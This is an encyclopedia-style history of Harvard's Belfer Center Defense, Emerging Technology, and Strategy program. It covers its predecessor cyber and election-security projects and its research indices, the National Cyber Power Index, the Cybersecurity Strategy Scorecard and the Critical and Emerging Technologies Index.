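# History of the Belfer Center's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program

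## Eric Rosenbach and the Belfer Center's defense and cyber projects before 2023

The Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program (DETS) is a research and training program at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, which is part of Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's school of public policy. It works on questions that involve both defense policy and new technology. Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff to the US secretary of defense, founded DETS in the summer of 2023 and directs it.

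According to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023*, DETS took on the defense policy issues that an earlier Defense Project had covered. Rosenbach had also led two other projects, one on cybersecurity and one on election security. The annual report describes no handover from either project to DETS, so their connection with the program is an inference from his leadership and the overlap in subject.

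Paul Doty founded the Belfer Center in 1973, and it has been named after its donors Robert and Renée Belfer since 1997. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Eric Rosenbach*, a biography with a note on the Center attached, describes it as the Kennedy School's main base for research and teaching on security, diplomacy, the environment, natural resources, and government policy toward science and technology. Most of that work happens in small projects. The Center's annual report for 2022 has nineteen entries for its projects and programs, on subjects from the Arctic to nuclear weapons. A faculty member or lecturer usually leads a project, working with a few paid staff, a changing group of fellows, many of them from government, and student research assistants. The Center had close to 250 fellows of all kinds that year. With so few permanent staff, a project depends heavily on the one or two people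 who run it. Most of what is known about these projects comes from the Center's own newsletters, press releases and annual reports, which are promotional.

Rosenbach, a former Army intelligence officer and Senate Intelligence Committee staff member, first worked at the Center from 2007 to 2010, according to *Eric Rosenbach*, a profile by the literary agency Carnicelli Literary Management. He ran the Center as executive director and taught courses on cyber issues and counterterrorism. He then spent about three years as the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy and a year as an assistant secretary of defense, with a portfolio that also included space and weapons of mass destruction. From 2015 to 2017 he was chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ash Carter. In that post, according to his Harvard Kennedy School biography, he helped set up the Defense Digital Service and the Defense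 Innovation Unit, two offices meant to bring new technology and technologists into the department.

Carter, a physicist who had first joined the Center in 1984, returned as its director in 2017. Rosenberg reported in *Ashton Carter Returns to Kennedy School* that he succeeded the political scientist Graham Allison. Rosenbach, who had run the secretary's office at the Pentagon with Carter, returned with him as co-director.

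### The Defense Project

The Defense Project mostly hosted people and events. Rosenbach directed it with the help of one coordinator. Its stated purpose was to educate future leaders in national security and to examine how civilian leaders and the uniformed military work together. The Center's 2022 report gives no founding date.

The project's largest activity was the National Security Fellowship, a ten-month program for military and intelligence officers that the Pentagon accepts in place of a year at one of its war colleges. The fellows were the project's main audience and produced much of its work. Visiting speakers met them in private sessions and spoke to the rest of the school at public events. The fellows wrote the research that the Center lists for the project in 2022, on topics such as Army recruiting and artificial intelligence in military medicine.

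The senior guests in 2022 included former director of national intelligence James Clapper, retired general Curtis Scaparrotti, and General Eric Smith, then the second-ranking officer of the Marine Corps. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also spoke with the fellows that May. In a more informal series, "Pizza and Pints," selected fellows talked with students off the record about matters such as sexual assault in the military and civil-military relations. The Center argued that these evenings let students ask officers questions they could not ask elsewhere. It published no attendance figures, so it is hard to tell whether the talks reached many students who were not already interested in defense.

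Defense and cyber work overlapped at the Center well before DETS. In 2023 Svenja Kirsch, a fellow of both the Defense Project and the Center's project on Europe, published a report with Bethan Saunders, a Kennedy School student, on Russian and Chinese cyber threats.

### The Cyber Project and the National Cyber Power Index

The Cyber Project began while Rosenbach was still at the Pentagon. In January 2016 the Belfer Center announced a $15 million gift from Robert and Renée Belfer and their son Laurence, which launched the project, then called the Cyber Security Project. Its first director, Michael Sulmeyer, had been director for plans and operations for cyber policy at the Defense Department. According to the Belfer Center's press release on his appointment, his research questions included what deterrence can do in cyberspace and how government and private companies can work together in a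 crisis. The steering group included the political scientist Joseph Nye and the former CIA director David Petraeus.

The founders modeled the project on the study of nuclear strategy. In its statement of aims, the project cites the Harvard scholars who came together during the Cold War to study the danger of a nuclear exchange, and proposes applying the same mix of disciplines to conflict between states in cyberspace.

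Sulmeyer returned to government, where he held posts at US Cyber Command, on the National Security Council staff and with the Army before becoming an assistant secretary, according to his U.S. Department of War biography. Lauren Zabierek, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had worked at the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, became executive director after she graduated from the Kennedy School in 2019. The sources don't show whether anyone held the post between them. By 2021 Rosenbach was the project's principal investigator, according to the Belfer Center's annual report for that year.

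Much of the project's work under Zabierek concerned protection within the United States. In 2022 the project argued for more investment in the regional offices of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. With the R Street Institute, a think tank, it studied what was blocking a federal data privacy law. It also held a day-long workshop on cybersecurity rules for water and wastewater utilities in Massachusetts.

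The best-known product to carry the project's name is the National Cyber Power Index, a ranking of 30 countries. The first edition came from a sister project, the China Cyber Policy Initiative, whose research director was Julia Voo, a former official at the British Embassy in Beijing. The Cyber Project published the second edition, and Rosenbach wrote the preface to both.

Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020), in *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, started from a complaint about earlier measures. Public discussion treated cyber power as the ability to attack, they argued, while states use cyber means for many purposes. They named seven:

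- surveillance of domestic groups
- national cyber defense
- control of information
- foreign intelligence
- commercial gain
- destruction of an adversary's infrastructure
- influence over international norms and technical standards

The 2022 edition added an eighth, amassing wealth, for example through ransomware or theft from banks. The team had wanted to include it in 2020 but lacked the data.

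For each objective a country receives two scores. The intent score reflects how far the country appears to pursue the objective, judged from its national strategies, its rhetoric and the cyber operations that others have attributed to it. The capability score is an average of several indicators, such as the number of military cyber personnel or the share of the population online. The team first puts the indicators on a common scale by min-max normalization, which sets the lowest country at the bottom of the scale and the highest at the top. Some indicators cut both ways: in 2020 a highly connected population raised a country's score for surveillance and lowered it for defense. Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, then multiplied the two scores and added up the results:

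Index score = sum over all objectives of (intent × average capability)

Because of the multiplication, a country with strong capabilities scores poorly on any objective it shows little sign of pursuing. The total rewards breadth, which the paper calls "comprehensiveness," so a state that is very strong on one objective will rank below one that is fairly good on most.

| Rank | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
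| 1 | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China |
| 3 | United Kingdom | Russia |
| 4 | Russia | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Netherlands | Australia |
| 6 | France | Netherlands |
| 7 | Germany | South Korea |
| 8 | Canada | Vietnam |
| 9 | Japan | France |
| 10 | Australia | Iran |

The top of the table is stable, but the lower places moved a great deal in two years. Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th as its rank for intent went from 16th to 3rd, while its capability stayed about the same. South Korea rose from 16th to 7th in the same way. Voo and colleagues caution that such shifts are relative and often follow from new public information, so a fall in the ranking does not mean that a country has grown weaker. They included an indicator if data existed for at least 21 of the 30 states, and estimated the missing values from similar countries or related measures. Three of Vietnam's capability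 indicators, including its military cyber staffing, were estimated this way.

Secrecy is a deeper problem. In the 2020 edition, a single attributed operation counted as evidence of intent, and the number of such operations counted toward capability. The index multiplied the two, so a state whose hackers were caught gained on both counts over one whose hackers went unnoticed. Voo and colleagues list Israel among the five countries most often called cyber superpowers, yet it came 11th in 2020 and 19th in 2022, and they suspected that its secrecy had lowered its rank. Experts at the team's feedback workshops also objected that the 2020 method gave a crude attack the same credit as a highly sophisticated one. The team agreed, but replied that public data do not allow a measure of technical complexity.

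Outside reactions were cautious. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who later commented on drafts of the 2022 edition, wrote in Schneier on Security's *Ranking National Cyber Power* (2020) that people should argue about the criteria and the method, but that he was glad someone had started the conversation. In a news report on the second edition carried by John Lothian News, one sceptic called the reading of strategies and military doctrine, much of it unpublished, "more art than science." Zabierek replied in the same report that the team knew the index's shortcomings and that it was "better than nothing." That seems a fair defense of the framework, which makes readers separate what a state wants from what it can do, but a weaker defense of the exact ranks.

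### Defending Digital Democracy

Rosenbach created the Defending Digital Democracy Project (D3P) at the Center in these years. It began on July 18, 2017, according to Axios' *Robby Mook, Matt Rhoades work to protect voting from cyberattack* (2017), eight months after a presidential election in which hackers had broken into Hillary Clinton's campaign. To lead it with him, Rosenbach recruited Robby Mook, who had managed Clinton's 2016 campaign, and Matt Rhoades, who had managed Mitt Romney's in 2012. Foreign hackers had targeted both campaigns. The pairing was meant to keep the project acceptable to both parties when any talk of Russian interference was partisan.

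The Belfer Center's *Defending Digital Democracy Project Aims to Protect Election Integrity* lists five aims for D3P: to find ways to share information about threats, write practical "playbooks" for campaigns and election officials, work out how democracies could deter attacks, assess new technologies such as blockchain, and bring together civic, technology and media leaders to work on defenses against information operations. Two other Kennedy School centers, the Institute of Politics and the Shorenstein Center, co-sponsored the project.

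Facebook gave the project $500,000 in seed money, Fortune (2017) reported. Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, sat on the project's senior advisory group with a Google security director, according to Wu in *Facebook Sponsors Kennedy School Project to Protect Elections from Hackers*. Facebook was an awkward source of funds. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune pointed out that the company had been a major platform for fake news and propaganda during the 2016 campaign.

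The Belfer Center's *Proposal for Bipartisan Political Information Sharing And Analysis Organization* (2017), a D3P memo from the same month, is relevant to the question of company influence, though it does not discuss Facebook's gift. The memo proposed a nonprofit through which campaigns and parties could share warnings about attacks, like those that rival firms in finance and other industries already used. It acknowledged that vendors' marketing dominates some of these industry bodies. To address this, it proposed that the campaigns and parties govern the new organization themselves, with technical experts from companies such as Facebook and Google as possible advisers.

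D3P published its first large product, a guide for campaigns, in November 2017. Debora Plunkett, a former head of the National Security Agency's information assurance directorate, led the team that wrote it. The advice was deliberately basic. The Belfer Center's *New Harvard Playbook Outlines Cybersecurity Essentials for Campaigns* lists using a commercial cloud service, requiring two-factor authentication, choosing long passwords, training staff, and knowing whom to call after a breach. In 2018, D3P published a second set of guides for state and local election officials.

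The project became best known for its tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis. The largest of the early ones took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2018. The organizers split participants among four fictitious states and simulated six months of events in an hour. In the simulation, hackers got into voter lists and phones, false claims about candidates and voting lines spread on social media, and the players had to respond as state, county and precinct officials. On the second day, they learned to run the same kind of exercise at home. The Belfer Center's *Election Officials from 38 States Learn to Fortify Elections Against Attacks* reports more than 120 election officials from 38 states; The Christian Science Monitor's *Political rivals join forces to protect America’s elections* reports more than 160.

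D3P later brought its exercises closer to the people who run polling places. In spring 2019 it helped Idaho and Virginia hold their first statewide exercises, with more than 120 officials in Idaho and nearly 100 in Virginia, according to the Belfer Center's *D3P Helps States Increase Security for 2020 Elections*. That December it trained 120 officials from 23 states and the District of Columbia to build "battle staffs," a military term for a headquarters team that tracks incidents and keeps everyone informed. Students did much of the work, including moderating and presenting, and about 30 of them were on the team in 2018.

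There is reasonable evidence that officials used D3P's materials and training. The Belfer Center (2018) reported that in January 2018 Kentucky's Democratic secretary of state and West Virginia's Republican secretary of state emailed the campaign guide to candidates in their states. At a conference that December, 45 officials from 23 states reviewed the midterm elections. The Belfer Center's *Election Officials Discuss Midterm Interference and Security Plans for 2020* records that 15 states had by then run their own training sessions after D3P's workshops, and that one of them had held 50. West Virginia's secretary of state said that when a power failure took down some voting machines on election day, his staff treated it like one more simulated problem and knew whom to call. According to the Belfer Center's *Defending Digital Democracy Project Advances Election Security*, North Carolina's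 elections director said that her office had applied D3P's models for the March 2020 primary and presented them to its 100 county offices.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from participants whom the Center quoted in its own publications. One exception is a Los Angeles Times (2019) report that a California county elections chief brought four employees to the December 2019 training. The repeated sessions in 15 states are better evidence than the praise, because the states had to commit time and staff to them. None of this shows whether the training made any election safer. Officials at the 2018 conference described the midterms as "too quiet," with little of the foreign activity of 2016, so the defenses had not yet been tested against the kind of attack they were built for.

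The sharpest public attack on D3P was a false claim that it had built the Iowa Democratic Party's troubled app for the February 2020 caucuses, the first contest of the presidential race. The project had trained both parties in Iowa before the vote. Social media users began making the claim the next morning, and some mainstream outlets repeated it. D3P needed a public statement and dozens of interviews to correct the story. Rosenbach said there was no evidence that anyone had spread the claim to subvert the caucuses. He blamed a mixture of misinformation, disinformation and irresponsible reporting, and D3P planned to use the episode in its later training.

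### Carter's death and the departures of 2022 and 2023

Carter died suddenly on October 24, 2022, and Rosenbach took charge of the Center. He already directed the Defense Project, was principal investigator of the Cyber Project, and chaired the projects on Europe and on diplomacy. The Center's executive director, Natalie Colbert, was on leave until the end of the year, and Zabierek, who led the Cyber Project with Rosenbach, was standing in for her.

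Two of the executive directors who had worked under Rosenbach on cyber and election security then went to CISA. Zabierek left in early 2023 to become a senior policy advisor there, and Cait Conley, a former executive director of D3P, became senior advisor to the agency's director the same year. The Center's 2023 report names no successor to Zabierek. D3P already had no entry of its own in the 2022 report, and it is unclear from the sources when it stopped work. Rosenbach's term as co-director ended in July 2023, when Meghan O'Sullivan, the head of the Center's Geopolitics of Energy Project, became director.

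## The founding of the program in 2023, and its staff, fellows and work

Rosenbach founded DETS the summer his co-directorship of the Belfer Center ended. He directed the program, and its other staff were Emily O'Toole, his executive assistant, and Olivia Leiwant, the program coordinator. The Belfer Center's annual report for 2023 still lists him as principal investigator of the Cyber Project and faculty chair of the project on Europe. It is unclear who paid for the program.

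DETS has a two-part mission, according to the Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy*, the program's main web page. One part is research that policymakers can use on problems where security and new technology meet. The other is preparing future leaders for public service. The page divides the work into three areas:

- defense policy, such as Europe's future security arrangements and plans for defending Taiwan
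- new technologies, including space, artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous systems, digital currencies and synthetic biology
- the execution of security strategy by governments

The stated reason for the third area is that good strategies, particularly on technology, too often fail through poor implementation. This area is also close to what Rosenbach teaches. His Harvard Kennedy School biography lists graduate courses on strategy execution and an online course on the subject for the public sector.

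### Which earlier projects DETS replaced

The Defense Project has the strongest case for being a direct predecessor of DETS, which took over its subjects. The project had its own entry in the Belfer Center's annual report for 2022 but not in the one for 2023. The change came partway through 2023, as the project was still holding events that April, including a conversation with Martin Romualdez, speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives. The National Security Fellowship then became part of DETS.

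The Cyber Project has a separate entry in the 2023 report, on the page before the DETS entry. It seems to describe a project that was winding down. It gives the project's focus only for "the early months of 2023," records two events, and lists Zabierek as executive director while reporting that she had left. No source establishes when the project closed or whether DETS formally absorbed it.

Some of its people and subjects did carry over. Rosenbach wrote the foreword to *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025), a DETS study of cyber policy by Heiding, O'Neill and Price, and presented the study as building on earlier Center research such as the National Cyber Power Index. Julia Voo, who had led that index, commented on the study's design. Rosenbach's cyber research seems to have moved to DETS, whether or not there was a formal transfer.

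DETS has a weaker link to Defending Digital Democracy (D3P). Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, visited DETS and spoke about securing the coming election and listening more to state and local election officials, whom D3P had trained. Otherwise, the main connection between the two is Rosenbach.

### Staff, fellows and students

The program stayed small. O'Toole and Leiwant were still on the team in March 2025, and Ethan Lee, a former editorial fellow at *Foreign Affairs*, had joined them as a research assistant. By June, Britney Tran, who had finished her undergraduate degree the year before, was both a research assistant for DETS and Rosenbach's faculty assistant.

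Fred Heiding, a computer security researcher who has helped find more than 45 software vulnerabilities, is the clearest example of a DETS fellow apart from the military and intelligence officers of the National Security Fellowship. He was a research fellow at DETS when he led the work on the Scorecard. The Belfer Center's *Our Team* has headings for faculty, staff, fellows and student researchers, but not for senior fellows.

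According to that page, Kennedy School students contribute to the program's research, and some have been co-authors. Lachlan Price, who was studying for master's degrees at the Kennedy School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the Scorecard's three authors. The program's other large publication of that year, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025), by Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, has ten authors, and at least four were recent graduates of the Kennedy School's master's programs. Eleanor Crane, a visiting fellow of the Center who teaches quantum computing at King's College London, was the only one of the ten with an academic post in any of the technologies covered. The team consulted outside experts, but it was young for a study that ranks countries in five technical fields.

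### The first year

The Belfer Center credits DETS with 13 research products in 2023, from policy briefs to long reports, and with 14 high-level events. The National Security Fellows led another 18 events for the Kennedy School community. These numbers are hard to interpret because the Center gives no titles for the 13 products, DETS existed for only about half the year, and some of the work may have started under the Defense Project.

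The first ten events listed in the Belfer Center's *DETS Events* ran from September 19 to October 31, 2023. Half were about Ukraine or European defense, and several of these were advertised as offering a practitioner's view, such as a pilot's on airpower in the war and an Army medical planner's on the needs of refugees. The others included events on the history of GPS, the oversight of biological research, and the law on lethal autonomous weapons. Eight of the ten were open only to people at Harvard, which fits a program whose mission is half training.

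DETS also drew senior officials, no doubt helped by Rosenbach's years at the Pentagon. General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, spoke in October 2023, with a National Security Fellow moderating. Later guests included General Saltzman, the head of the Space Force and a former National Security Fellow, and Mircea Geoană, NATO's deputy secretary general. Stephanie Nguyen, chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, discussed how to regulate private AI development while keeping US firms competitive. Students talked with Admiral Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about AI agents and about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. These sessions gave students access to people they would rarely meet otherwise, though the Belfer Center's evidence of what they learned is limited to a few quotations from attendees.

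### The Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard

A national cybersecurity strategy sets out a government's goals for protecting computer networks and who should do what to reach them. Heiding and colleagues compared the strategies of Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States to help officials write future ones. Rosenbach helped conceive the project and supported it for about a year through DETS. Heiding's slide presentation, *National Cybersecurity Strategies* (2024), lists Rosenbach as a team member.

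The team looked for technically advanced countries that supported the "rules-based international order" and had published a detailed strategy in English since 2021. It also wanted varied approaches, with no more than two countries from any major region. No Middle Eastern country qualified, mainly because the region's strategies were out of date or lacked detail.

The researchers then broke each strategy into 70 elements, such as the role it gives to law enforcement. The elements fall into five categories: protecting people and infrastructure, building capacity, forming partnerships, assigning responsibilities, and communicating clear policy. To make their judgments less subjective, they first checked each strategy against 268 yes-or-no criteria. They then compared it with the other six and rated it "leading," "meeting the bar" or "lagging" on each element. They also interviewed about three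 dozen people, most of them current or former cyber officials, and asked more than a dozen experts and officials to review the results.

Heiding and colleagues rated the US strategy highest, though they thought it fell far short on protecting individuals and their data. They also rated Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom highly. Germany's strategy was detailed but had no strong overall vision. South Korea's had a clear vision, built around the threat from North Korea, but too little detail on how to carry it out. Japan's was weak overall but had an unusually strong focus on vulnerable groups. Most of the seven strategies included little on small businesses or on how a government could make security financially worthwhile for companies. To address these gaps, they recommended better incentives for companies, more trust between companies and government after an attack, more attention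 to vulnerable people, a larger workforce, and named officials with measurable targets.

The Scorecard deliberately gives no overall score. Heiding and colleagues argue that a single score depends on arbitrary weights and makes unlike policies interchangeable, so that training more specialists could make up for unprotected power stations. Their best example is the 2024 index of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which Bangladesh scores above Australia and Egypt above Japan. They say the Center's own National Cyber Power Index also has such problems.

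The relative rating has limits too, because a country can rank first in a weak field. The team acknowledges that the Scorecard also favors newer strategies, because later drafters could learn from earlier ones and had seen recent threats such as generative AI. Price had worked on Australia's 2023–2030 strategy as a consultant at McKinsey, which his biography in the Scorecard discloses. This is a reason for some caution about Australia's high rating.

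The larger limitation is that the team judged documents, not what governments did with them. Heiding and colleagues have a good reason for this, since so many things affect the number of cyberattacks that it is nearly impossible to tell which policy prevented one. Still, a well-written plan that nobody carries out would do well on this test, even though executing strategy is one of DETS's three focus areas.

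### The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index

On June 5, 2025, three months after the Scorecard, DETS published an index and online dashboard ranking 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. The index uses the kind of overall score that Heiding's team had criticized. Rosenbach and colleagues wanted policymakers to be able to compare countries across several technologies at once, since most existing measures cover a single field or region.

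The calculation has several steps. The team divided each sector into eight to ten "pillars," such as funding, skilled people or computing power, and collected more than 3,375 data points for them. It put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 by min-max normalization, the method that the National Cyber Power Index had used. Where a pillar has two measures, the team averaged them and rescaled the result. It then combined the pillars into a sector score, and the sectors into a total:

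Sector score = 100 × sum over pillars of (pillar weight × normalized pillar score)

Index score = sum over sectors of (sector weight × sector score)

The Index's annex illustrates the scoring with a hypothetical country. The country averages 150 high-quality papers across five fields of biotechnology, compared with about 2,374 for the leading country, so it scores 0.063 for publications. It has 10,000 employees in top drug and biotechnology companies, compared with about 814,000 for the leader, so it scores 0.012 for employees. After averaging and rescaling, its score for human capital in biotechnology is about 0.041. Because the scoring uses raw totals, one or two very large countries set the top of the scale and smaller ones bunch near the bottom. Rosenbach and colleagues chose totals for funding because they wanted to measure a country's actual capacity, not its effort relative to its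 size.

The team set the sector weights by rating each technology from one to five on six criteria, including geopolitical significance, military as well as civilian use, and time to maturity.

| Sector | Weight | Leading places |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 35% | United States first; China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all ahead of Europe |
| AI | 25% | United States, with China and Europe roughly tied behind it |
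| Biotechnology | 20% | United States narrowly ahead of China; Europe third |
| Space | 15% | United States, China, Russia |
| Quantum | 5% | United States, China, Europe |

Overall, the United States ranks first and China second, followed at a distance by Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany. Together, the European countries score about half the US total and two-thirds of China's, which would put China at roughly three-quarters of the US score. The European total covers seven countries, including Turkey and the United Kingdom but not Switzerland, although the biotechnology chapter names the Swiss company Novartis as one of Europe's giants.

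Users can change the weights on the dashboard, which partly answers the objection that any weighting is arbitrary. The United States stays first whatever the sector weights, because it leads in all five sectors, but the weights matter more for countries further down the ranking. South Korea was tenth in biotechnology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What About Bio, the Future Growth Engine?*, and owes its high overall rank to semiconductors, the sector with the largest weight. The newspaper reports that rank as fifth, which fits the Index if Europe counts as one entry.

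The weakest part of the method is the choice of measures. For AI the team used these:

| Pillar | Weight | What the team counted |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15% | Supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband subscriptions per capita |
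| Accuracy of top models | 10% | How often a country's best language models beat others on tests |
| International role | 2.5% | Part played in AI summits, safety commitments and global initiatives |
| Regulation | 2.5% | AI-related laws passed from 2016 to 2023 |

Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Publications are a poor measure of talent when companies make many of the breakthroughs. A count of supercomputers misses much of the computing power that countries use for AI. The team cites the United Arab Emirates, which controls far more through the company G42 than such measures show. For China, they added $2.16 billion in government-guided funds to the private investment figure because public and private money are not clearly separated there.

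The table also doesn't measure how widely a country uses AI. Yet in *US, China and Europe*, an Italian newspaper article about the Index, Rosenbach and Giannone argue that the winner in AI will be the country that best builds it into its state and economy. By that standard, the Index measures what helps a country succeed but omits the main test of success.

The mismatch is more serious in biotechnology, where the pillar called "pharmaceutical production" counts patents. Patents are evidence of invention, but weak evidence of how much medicine a country makes. This weakens the Index's support for the claim that China dominates drug production. The claim matters because the team's most widely reported conclusion was that China has its best immediate chance of overtaking the United States in biotechnology. NBC DFW led with that conclusion, alongside reports of layoffs and empty laboratories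 around Boston.

Most of the data come from 2023, so the AI ranking was already old when it appeared. A single edition also cannot measure a trend. When Rosenbach and colleagues write that China is closing the gap, they rely on evidence from outside the rankings, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025. Where a country had no published figure, the team estimated one from variables such as its population and GDP. These estimates build in some of the strong correlation between the indicators and GDP per capita, though the team's explanation, that wealth and technology really are linked, is plausible.

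The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, assesses the same rivalry very differently. MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race* compared the Index with ASPI's finding that China led in 57 of 64 technologies. In ASPI's next update, China led in 66 of 74 technologies, according to the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker*.

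The two results are compatible because ASPI measures something narrower. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) explains that ASPI tracks research performance through the most cited tenth of papers and does not try to measure a country's overall strength. Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objected on similar grounds to an earlier ASPI report. In CSET's *Is China Gaining a Lead in the Tech Arms Race?*, she argues that published research is different from innovation or technological leadership. Her point favors the Index's broader approach, although the Index uses ASPI's publication data for some of its scores.

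The team urged Washington to work more closely with Europe, Japan and South Korea, since no country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips. It also called for an end to "volatile actions on trade" and to the government's clashes with universities, a matter in which Harvard had an obvious interest. The Belfer Center later featured the Index in an account of its impact in 2025. Journalists in several countries covered the Index, but it is unclear whether any government has used it to make a decision.

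## The program's place in the Belfer Center under Meghan O'Sullivan

O'Sullivan became director on July 1, 2023, the same summer that Rosenbach founded DETS. She had taught at the Kennedy School since 2008, and she mainly researches how changes in energy supply affect relations between states. Earlier she was deputy national security adviser for Iraq and Afghanistan under President George W. Bush, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Meghan O'Sullivan*.

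Rosenbach had the idea for DETS before O'Sullivan took over, so the program did not come from her agenda for the Center, though it suited much of it. In *Passing the Reins* (2023), a Belfer Center newsletter article from that spring, he said he looked forward to teaching more and to running a project on US security strategy for emerging technologies.

### The Belfer Overlap

O'Sullivan set out that agenda in the Belfer Center's *Charting a Bold Path Forward*, her first letter as director. She named three forces that drive world events: competition between great powers, technology and its effect on geopolitics, and the energy transition from fossil fuels to cleaner sources. She drew them as overlapping circles and called the area where they meet "the Belfer Overlap." She wrote that some work outside it would continue, but that she would focus her own attention on the Overlap.

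The wording changed over the next two years. In her summer 2024 essay, *Charting a Bold Path Forward*, O'Sullivan turned the three forces into goals: a more peaceful world order, technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, and a global economy that runs on clean energy. She described the focus as "substantial—although not exclusive." In its account of 2025, the Belfer Center listed the three parts as technology, the evolving international order, and the energy transition. The international order is a broader subject than great power competition, the term it replaced. Great power competition mostly concerns the United States, China and Russia, while the international order also includes countries such as India and Brazil, which the Center had begun to study.

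DETS fits two of the three circles but has little to do with energy, so a strict reading would place it outside the Overlap, where all three meet. O'Sullivan has interpreted the Overlap more loosely. In the Belfer Center's *2024 Director's Letter* (2024), she counted nuclear arms control and cooperation in the Arctic as examples of earlier work that fits. The Overlap is therefore more useful for predicting which new work the Center would take on than which existing work it would end.

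### Which projects ended and which began

The Center's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 both have nineteen project entries, and all but two have the same headings. That makes the list look more stable than it was, since two of the 2023 entries describe projects that had closed or were winding down. By mid-2026 the Belfer Center's *Programs* page had eighteen entries, six of them programs and twelve of them projects. The main changes were these:

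| Project | 2022 report | 2023 report | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Project | Own entry | No entry; DETS covers its subjects | DETS continues |
| Cyber Project | Own entry | Own entry, on work in early 2023 | Absent from the 2025 report |
| Technology and Public Purpose | Own entry | Inactive from summer 2023 | Absent from the 2025 report |
| Security and Global Health | Shared an entry with Homeland Security | No entry | Homeland Security continues |
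| Europe and the Transatlantic Relationship | Own entry | Own entry | Part of a wider research area from 2025 |
| Future of Diplomacy | Own entry | Own entry | Absent from the 2025 report |
| Africa Futures | A series of events on Africa | No entry | Active as a project by 2024 |
| Middle Powers | None | None | Began in 2024 |
| ETSAGP | None | None | Began in September 2024 |

The 2025 report is a selection of highlights, so a project that is absent from it may still exist.

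The Center announced only one closure outright, that of Carter's Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP), which worked to make new technologies serve the public good. Rosenbach was its faculty director in 2023. In its last months, TAPP finished a two-year study of digital platforms with the Shorenstein Center and published a proposal for a federal agency to enforce standards on the companies that run those platforms. The Belfer Center then reported that TAPP was "no longer active" as of that summer, without giving a reason.

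The Center did not describe DETS as a replacement for TAPP, although DETS started just as TAPP stopped, and under the same person. TAPP focused mainly on what technology companies do to the public, a subject fairly different from defense strategy.

Rosenbach's name headed six of the nineteen entries in 2023: DETS, TAPP, the Cyber Project, and the projects on Europe, diplomacy and Korea. Of these, only DETS and the Europe project appear by name in the Center's account of 2025. It is unclear what became of the Future of Diplomacy Project, or whether Rosenbach still chairs the Europe project.

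In 2025 the Belfer Center made the Evolving International Order a formal research area with three parts: the Europe project, the Middle Powers Project, and a new initiative on "Adversarial Alignment," which appears to mean cooperation among US rivals. The Center released a task force report on transatlantic defense at the Munich Security Conference that February, and Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, joined the Europe project as a senior fellow in the fall. The Middle Powers Project published the first five of thirteen planned country studies in November, on Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. DETS stayed outside the research area, despite its early interest in European defense.

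### A second technology program

The most important new program for DETS was the Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy (ETSAGP). The Belfer Center launched it in September 2024 to help policymakers benefit from new technologies while managing extreme risks, and to train leaders who understand both technology and policy (Belfer Center, 2024). Its planned subjects included U.S.-China technology competition, international rules for AI and bioengineering, and the geopolitics of clean energy.

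Its director, Michael McQuade, had been vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, head of science and technology at the manufacturer United Technologies, and head of 3M's medical products division. He had also served on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon.

The plan for the program probably came from O'Sullivan at least as much as from Jeremy Weinstein, who had become dean of the Kennedy School three months before the launch. She had already announced a project on technology and geopolitics in her summer essay. *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology*, Mao and Patel's article in the student newspaper, presented the program as the first major step in Weinstein's technology agenda, and he did say at the launch that the school should "close the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington, D.C."

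ETSAGP began with six fellows, whose subjects included responsible AI, space architecture, and competition with China in biotechnology. The fellowship is for doctoral students and recent doctoral graduates. It lasts ten months and pays students up to about $70,000 and graduates up to about $80,000, according to the Belfer Center's call for applications, *Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship*. In April 2026 the Belfer Center added the Nova Fellows Program, which brings in senior technologists from private companies.

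The program also pays for research by Harvard professors. It worked with the university's engineering school to choose three teams for two-year projects on AI in democracy movements, trade policy for AI, and the strain large data centers put on electricity grids. Its fellows led study groups for students, including one on AI in "theater campaigning," the planning of military operations across a region.

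Two larger initiatives followed in 2025. Move37 develops AI tools for negotiation, diplomacy and crisis management, and guidelines for institutions that might use them. The Belfer Center's summary of ETSAGP's first year, *Highlights of the 2024-2025 Achievements of the ETSAGP Program*, called these tools "powerful, validated," though the team was still developing them. Move37 hosted an official event at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and gave a demonstration at Harvard in April. These events show interest in the idea but are not evidence that the tools make negotiators better.

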